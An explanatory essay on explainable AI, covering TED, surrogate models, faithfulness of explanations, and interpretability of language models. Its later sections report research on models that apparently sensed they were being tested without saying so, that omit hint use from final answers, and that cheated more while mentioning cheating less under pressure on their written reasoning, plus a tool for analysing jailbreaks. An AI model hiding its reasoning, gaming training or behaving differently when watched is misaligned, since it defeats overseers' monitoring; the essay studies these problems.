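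Checking for discrimination may not require an explanation of any single decision. In Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, Peter Norvig imagines a lender telling him he had too little collateral. That might be the real reason, or the lender might have disliked his skin colour, and the explanation alone wouldn't show which. He recommends also checking for bias across many decisions. With the two-rule model, Carol could at least see that skin colour isn't among the conditions, but she would still need Norvig's check to find out whether the conditions put one group at a disadvantage.

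### Does the consumer settle it?

Hind's view that explanations depend on the consumer applies to both sides of this dispute, because whether a model is readable also depends on who is reading it. Rudin similarly calls interpretability specific to a field and declines to give one definition for every purpose. Carol might struggle to understand a condition labelled "NetFractionRevolvingBurden", its name in the FICO data, until someone explained it to her.

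Hind and colleagues regard precise descriptions of a model, whether direct or through a simpler model, as most relevant to system builders. For everyone else, these descriptions may be only the "seeds" of an explanation, and they are inadequate if the features make no sense to people.

Stumpf (2022) summarises an earlier study in which people understood rule-based explanations best and had serious trouble with explanations based on similar cases. This casts some doubt on Arya and colleagues' suggestion of showing a loan officer similar past applicants. But people's preferences varied a great deal, and a surrogate can also take the form of rules.

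Amit Dhurandhar, who worked with Hind on both IBM papers, distinguishes understanding an opaque model from communicating that understanding to the user in KDnuggets' *Explaining the Explainable AI* (2020). Researchers could build a series of simpler and simpler models, and only the last would have to make sense to the user. The way to communicate the understanding depends on the user, but its accuracy doesn't. Each extra model in the series could also lose information about the original.

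The harm an unfaithful explanation can do depends partly on the consumer. An engineer can check it by running the model again, but Carol has only her letter. So the people Hind and colleagues expect to struggle most with complexity are also the least able to spot a mistake, which is a reason to favour readable models for decisions like hers. But the bank chooses the model, and it may want to keep an opaque one it already has.

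### Explaining large language models

Nobody has a short set of rules that could do the work of a large language model (LLM). IBM's newer toolkit for these models therefore offers only post-hoc explanations. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) presents three local methods for showing which parts of a user's input influenced the model's answer. Dennis Wei also worked on the TED paper, but Hind is not an author of *ICX360*.

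The first method, MExGen, extends LIME and SHAP to text. In one example, where a model summarises a news report about a human skull found beside a motorway in Shropshire, MExGen removes parts of the report and measures how much this lowers the probability of the model writing the same summary. It starts with large pieces such as sentences, then divides some of them further, which saves time on long documents. If a company lets outsiders see only the model's text, not its probabilities, MExGen compares the wording of the answers instead.

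CELL produces contrastive explanations. In one example, a model was asked for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles and answered "Airline". When CELL changed "way" to "price", the answer became "$1,099". This shows that the word mattered, but that is to be expected because changing it changed the question. A traveller would more likely want to know why the model recommended flying over taking the train.

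The third method, Token Highlighter, needs access to the model's internal calculations. It can examine jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something it should refuse. Wei and colleagues use a prompt about training recruits in self-defence, and measure how strongly each part pushes the model towards agreeing to help. The sentence asking how to cause physical harm scores highest, at 0.19, but the two harmless-looking sentences score 0.15 and 0.14, so the method doesn't separate the harmful request very clearly from the rest.

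The toolkit can test whether its importance scores are faithful by changing the highest-scoring parts of the prompt first and seeing how much the output changes. It doesn't explain what happens inside the model between prompt and answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study that directly, and some of them hoped to explain it completely.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic used to concentrate on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into readable components and working out how these interact. This proved difficult, and the team now gives priority to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are that Anthropic needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real systems, and that newer models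 can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present an Anthropic tool that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. They train one copy of the model to describe a list of internal numbers in words, and a second copy to recover the numbers from the description. A more accurate recovery means that the description contains more information about the numbers. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested when its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward faithfulness, so the researchers checked their case studies with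 other methods. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying methods that monitor internal activity directly becomes more urgent as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

Rudin's worry that an explanation can fit the output but name the wrong cause also applies here. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two internal components that seemed to represent green and became active when a model was asked the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did not change it, because that component mainly concerned numerical colour codes in computer programs. Researchers relying on the usual descriptions could easily have picked the wrong component. They could check by intervening in the model, whereas a bank customer reading a surrogate's rules could not.

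Some researchers think language models are much more readable than this suggests. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports that in a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B by the interpretability company Goodfire, roughly 90% of the units had one main function and only 2–4% remained unexplained. An OpenAI project he started in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, using weaker tools. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the work but points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether it applies to those labs' unpublished designs.

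If Cammarata is right, people can read most of the parts of a large model, but that doesn't mean they can follow them all together. Rudin says a person can keep no more than about seven things in mind at once, give or take two, and the two credit rules already contain six conditions.

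## Can a model be taught to give the explanations people want?

Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED) starts from the person receiving the explanation, whereas LIME, surrogates and contrastive methods start from the model. In *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) say that TED's main motivation is that a meaningful explanation is "quite subjective", citing Hind's *XRDS* article. They reason that developers therefore need to find out from consumers what is meaningful to them. TED puts that information in the training data.

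Hind and colleagues compare TED to training a new loan officer. A supervisor goes through some applications with the officer, saying which to approve or reject and giving reasons such as "insufficient salary" or "too much existing debt". In time the officer decides alone and gives the kinds of reasons the supervisor gave. A model trained with TED learns in the same way, from examples that include reasons.

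### How TED works

Ordinary training data pair the features of each case, X, with a label, Y. TED adds an explanation, E, which can be a sentence, a number or an image, as long as someone can list every distinct explanation. In the simplest version, a program gives each explanation a number and merges that number with the label into a single new class, YE. Developers then train any standard classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, to predict YE from X. The program splits each prediction back into a decision and an explanation.

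Hind and colleagues illustrate this with eight cancer patients and three treatments.

| Patients | Treatment (Y) | Explanation (E) | Merged class (YE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 1 | A1 |
| 3 and 4 | A | 2 | A2 |
| 5 and 6 | B | 3 | B3 |
| 7 | B | 4 | B4 |
| 8 | C | 5 | C5 |

The three treatments have become five classes, because doctors recommend A for two different reasons and B for two others. If the classifier predicts B4 for a ninth patient, the doctor sees treatment B with explanation 4. The classifier has no information that A1 and A2 are the same treatment, so confusing them counts as much in training as confusing two different treatments. Splitting the treatments also leaves fewer examples of each class. There were three examples of treatment B, but there is only one of B4.

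The explanations don't have to mention the features. A bank could use "loan information is not trustworthy", which no single feature records. It could also give reasons while keeping its algorithm secret. An auditor could ask for every reason the system might give for refusing a loan, since TED gives only reasons it was trained on.

Hind and colleagues also say that TED's explanations are guaranteed to match the complexity and "mental model" of the field, because an expert in the field creates them. But the expert and the consumer may be different people. Bob may not understand a phrase such as "excessive revolving utilisation", even if a loan officer wrote it. Hind and colleagues suggest keeping several versions of each explanation, for example one for a first-time borrower and another for a loan officer or regulator. That would help if whoever writes Bob's version knows what he can understand.

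### Learning reasons that came from rules

Data sets with human explanations were not readily available, so Hind and colleagues generated explanations from rules for their first two tests. For tic-tac-toe, they labelled 4,520 board positions with a preferred move and one of four reasons. The preferred move was a winning move if there was one, then a move that blocked the opponent, then one that threatened to win, and otherwise an empty square. With nine squares and four reasons, the network needed 36 outputs instead of nine.

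When the researchers trained the network on moves alone, it chose the preferred move in 96.5% of the test positions. When they added reasons to the training, it chose the preferred move in 97.4% and gave the correct explanation in 96.3%. They had held back a tenth of the positions for testing, so the improvement in moves is about four positions out of 452. A difference this small is weak evidence that adding reasons improved the moves, though it does suggest that adding them did no harm.

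The loan test used the FICO credit data and the two rules that would have refused Carol. Each of the eight possible explanations stated which rule applied and whether the applicant passed it or failed on the risk estimate, the debt burden or both. Carol's would be that her debt burden is too high under rule 1.

The rules matched the real repayment records only 72% of the time. TED needs every explanation to agree with its label, so the researchers changed the labels that disagreed with the rules, and the labels no longer recorded who had repaid. A random forest trained on the altered labels alone was 99.2% accurate. Adding explanations raised this to 99.6%, with 99.4% of explanations correct. Hind and colleagues say that these figures may be "artificially high" because of how they made the data. The forest had only to relearn two short rules from thousands of examples, which is much easier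 than learning how a loan officer thinks.

### More explanations, disagreement and missing data

Real training data would be less tidy, so Hind, Wei and Zhang tested what happens when there are more explanations and when some are inconsistent or missing. They again used the FICO applications, with new rules meant to imitate a loan officer, and added a data set of 9,999 employees, modelled on real records, for predicting who might leave a company. One of the three, who had 17 years' experience as a manager, wrote the rules for the employee data with help from IBM's rule-learning algorithm. The explanations included "promotion lag", meaning that an employee thinks their last promotion was too long ago. What counted as too long could vary between parts of the company.

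On the loan data, random forests stayed almost 100% accurate for both decisions and explanations, even with more than 30 possible explanations. Two of the other three classifiers became unstable, and their average accuracy on explanations sometimes fell to 50%. With one of these, LightGBM, a model trained on decisions alone sometimes beat its TED counterpart by 40%. TED can be used with any classifier, as Hind and colleagues claimed, but how well it works depends on which one is used.

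To imitate disagreement between loan officers, the researchers made the cutoffs in their rules uncertain. The chance that an officer would judge a debt burden x to be at or below a cutoff t was

g((t − x) / τσ), where g(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

σ is how much burdens vary among applicants, and τ sets how much officers disagree. Suppose burdens above 60 count as high and τσ is 5. An applicant with a burden of 65 then has a 27% chance of not being classed as "high debt", while one with a burden of 80 has only a 2% chance. The researchers also simulated officers who misread a category as the one next to it. Accuracy fell gradually as they added noise, and random forests did nearly as well as a program that was given the original rules. But all these simulated officers share one theory of who deserves credit and differ only slightly in how they apply it. Officers with different theories would be harder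 to imitate.

Writing an explanation for every example could be a lot of work. The researchers removed explanations at random, trained a separate model on the cases that still had them, and used it to fill in the missing ones. When 10% of the training cases, about 790 loan applications, kept their explanations, accuracy fell only slightly, except with one unstable classifier. The researchers suggest that the concepts may have been logical enough to learn from a few examples. If so, human explanations that follow no simple logic would need more examples.

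They also say that TED works best when people make the decisions and write the explanations at the same time. A loan officer who rejects an application can explain that decision, but may not know why a customer defaulted two years later. So TED is less useful to a bank that trains its model on repayment records, as many banks would want to.

Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019) used data from human judgements in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*. In one test, a model predicted how pleasant a molecule would smell and explained its prediction using 19 other qualities, such as "musky" or "burnt", which 49 people had rated. The model's inputs were thousands of chemical measurements that would mean nothing to most consumers, so TED should suit this kind of problem. The best version put 65% of the molecules in the correct one of three pleasantness bands,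 compared with 52% for a standard model, but the test had only 69 molecules. Its ratings for the other qualities were off by about half a level on a three-level scale.

The other test used photographs of skin, with three possible diagnoses. A non-expert had sorted the images for each diagnosis into groups that looked alike, 47 in all, and each image's group served as its explanation. The version that diagnosed best was right 73% of the time, up from 70%, but it chose the correct group for only 34% of images. The version that explained best chose the correct group for only 45%, far below the 99.4% on the loan data. A group number also explains little to a patient unless someone describes what the images in that group have in common.

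### A reason people accept may not be the real one

In every one of these tests, an explanation counts as correct if it matches the one attached to the case. Codella and colleagues write what TED tries to learn as

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) × p(e | y, x).

The first factor on the right is the chance of decision y for a case with features x. The second is the chance that an expert would give explanation e for that decision. Neither factor describes how the model arrives at y, so TED can score perfectly without being faithful.

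Suppose a bank's officers turn down applicants from one district and write "insufficient job stability" on the forms. A model trained on those forms could learn to associate an address in that district with the class "refuse, insufficient job stability". It would then refuse new applicants because of their address and give job stability as the reason. It could score 100%, because the officers would have made the same decisions and given the same reasons.

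Hind and colleagues hope that asking for explanations will expose bias, since a biased decision is harder to justify. They also expect cases with the same explanation to have similar features, so a case that differs from the others could be a warning sign. These checks might catch careless officers, but an officer who wants to hide a prejudice only has to give a respectable explanation.

TED's simplest version has one advantage. It predicts the decision and the reason together as a single class, so it doesn't make a decision first and then produce a reason to justify it. But the reason named in the class may not be what led the model to choose that class. The bank could test this by lowering an applicant's debt and checking whether the model still predicts "refuse, too much debt". Hind and colleagues measured accuracy instead. Their loan result means that when the model gave high debt as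 the reason, the applicant nearly always had high debt by the rules' standard. Carol could check whether her debt was high by that standard, but not whether it led the model to refuse her.

They respond to the problem of faithfulness by saying that TED tries to "replicate the reasoning process of a human domain user" rather than examine the model's reasoning. They think looking inside the model is better suited to the people who build it. They add that people prefer simple, general and coherent explanations, even when other explanations are more likely.

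This approach suits a doctor who wants to compare a recommendation with what a colleague would say. If the model recommends surgery for a reason that plainly doesn't fit the patient, she has grounds to distrust it. The approach is less useful to someone contesting a bank's decision, who needs to know how the bank actually made it. And if people prefer simple explanations to likelier ones, their approval is poor evidence that an explanation is true. TED also reproduces people's decisions and the phrases they use to explain them, but not necessarily the reasoning that connects the two.

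Liao and Varshney call explanations learned from human ones "a complete approximation". They think these could still help laypeople who struggle to understand machine learning but want a sense of whether a prediction is valid. They also say developers are responsible for telling people about the limits of approximate explanations. For TED, that would mean telling Bob that the reason in his letter is the one an officer would probably have given.

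### What language models write about their reasoning

Large language models often write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider this text faithful if it names all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer, though it can leave out minor calculations. They argue that the text often fails this test but still sounds convincing.

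One of their examples resembles TED. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. It relied partly on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, its explanation was the school method of adding the digits and carrying. Most people would accept that explanation, and a TED model trained on pupils' worked sums would probably produce the same one.

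A more systematic test is to plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's response acknowledges using it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights this way, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, between 39.7% and 89.9% of responses acknowledged it, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a consumer who reads only the answer would miss most of them. The exact rates are uncertain because Young earlier found that different ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

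Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses an existing training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before. The run was small and not part of any released model, but the comparison is good evidence that the pressure changed what the model wrote.

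These findings don't carry over directly to TED. A language model can use its written steps to work out an answer, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that these steps tend to be faithful when the model needs them for the task. TED produces its explanation together with the decision, so the explanation plays no part in reaching it. A TED model also chooses from a fixed list of explanations, so it can't replace an awkward reason with a new one. The pressure in Google's run damaged a source of evidence about the model's reasoning that TED never offered. In both cases, though, training an explanation to satisfy a judge doesn't make it faithful.

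Developers could instead teach a model what changes its behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behaviour in language models and then edited the prompts to find the cause. One model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They trained models on the results of many such experiments to predict whether a given edit would change the models' own behaviour. The models' predictions improved even on kinds of prompt they hadn't seen in training.

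A bank could do something similar with TED by keeping the officers' phrases but accepting "too much debt" as a training explanation only if lowering the applicant's debt changed the model's decision. It would need to repeat the check after retraining, because the new model might respond to different features. Karvonen and colleagues had mixed results when they trained models to write full explanations instead of answering yes or no, so it isn't yet clear how well this would work for the kind of letter Bob needs.
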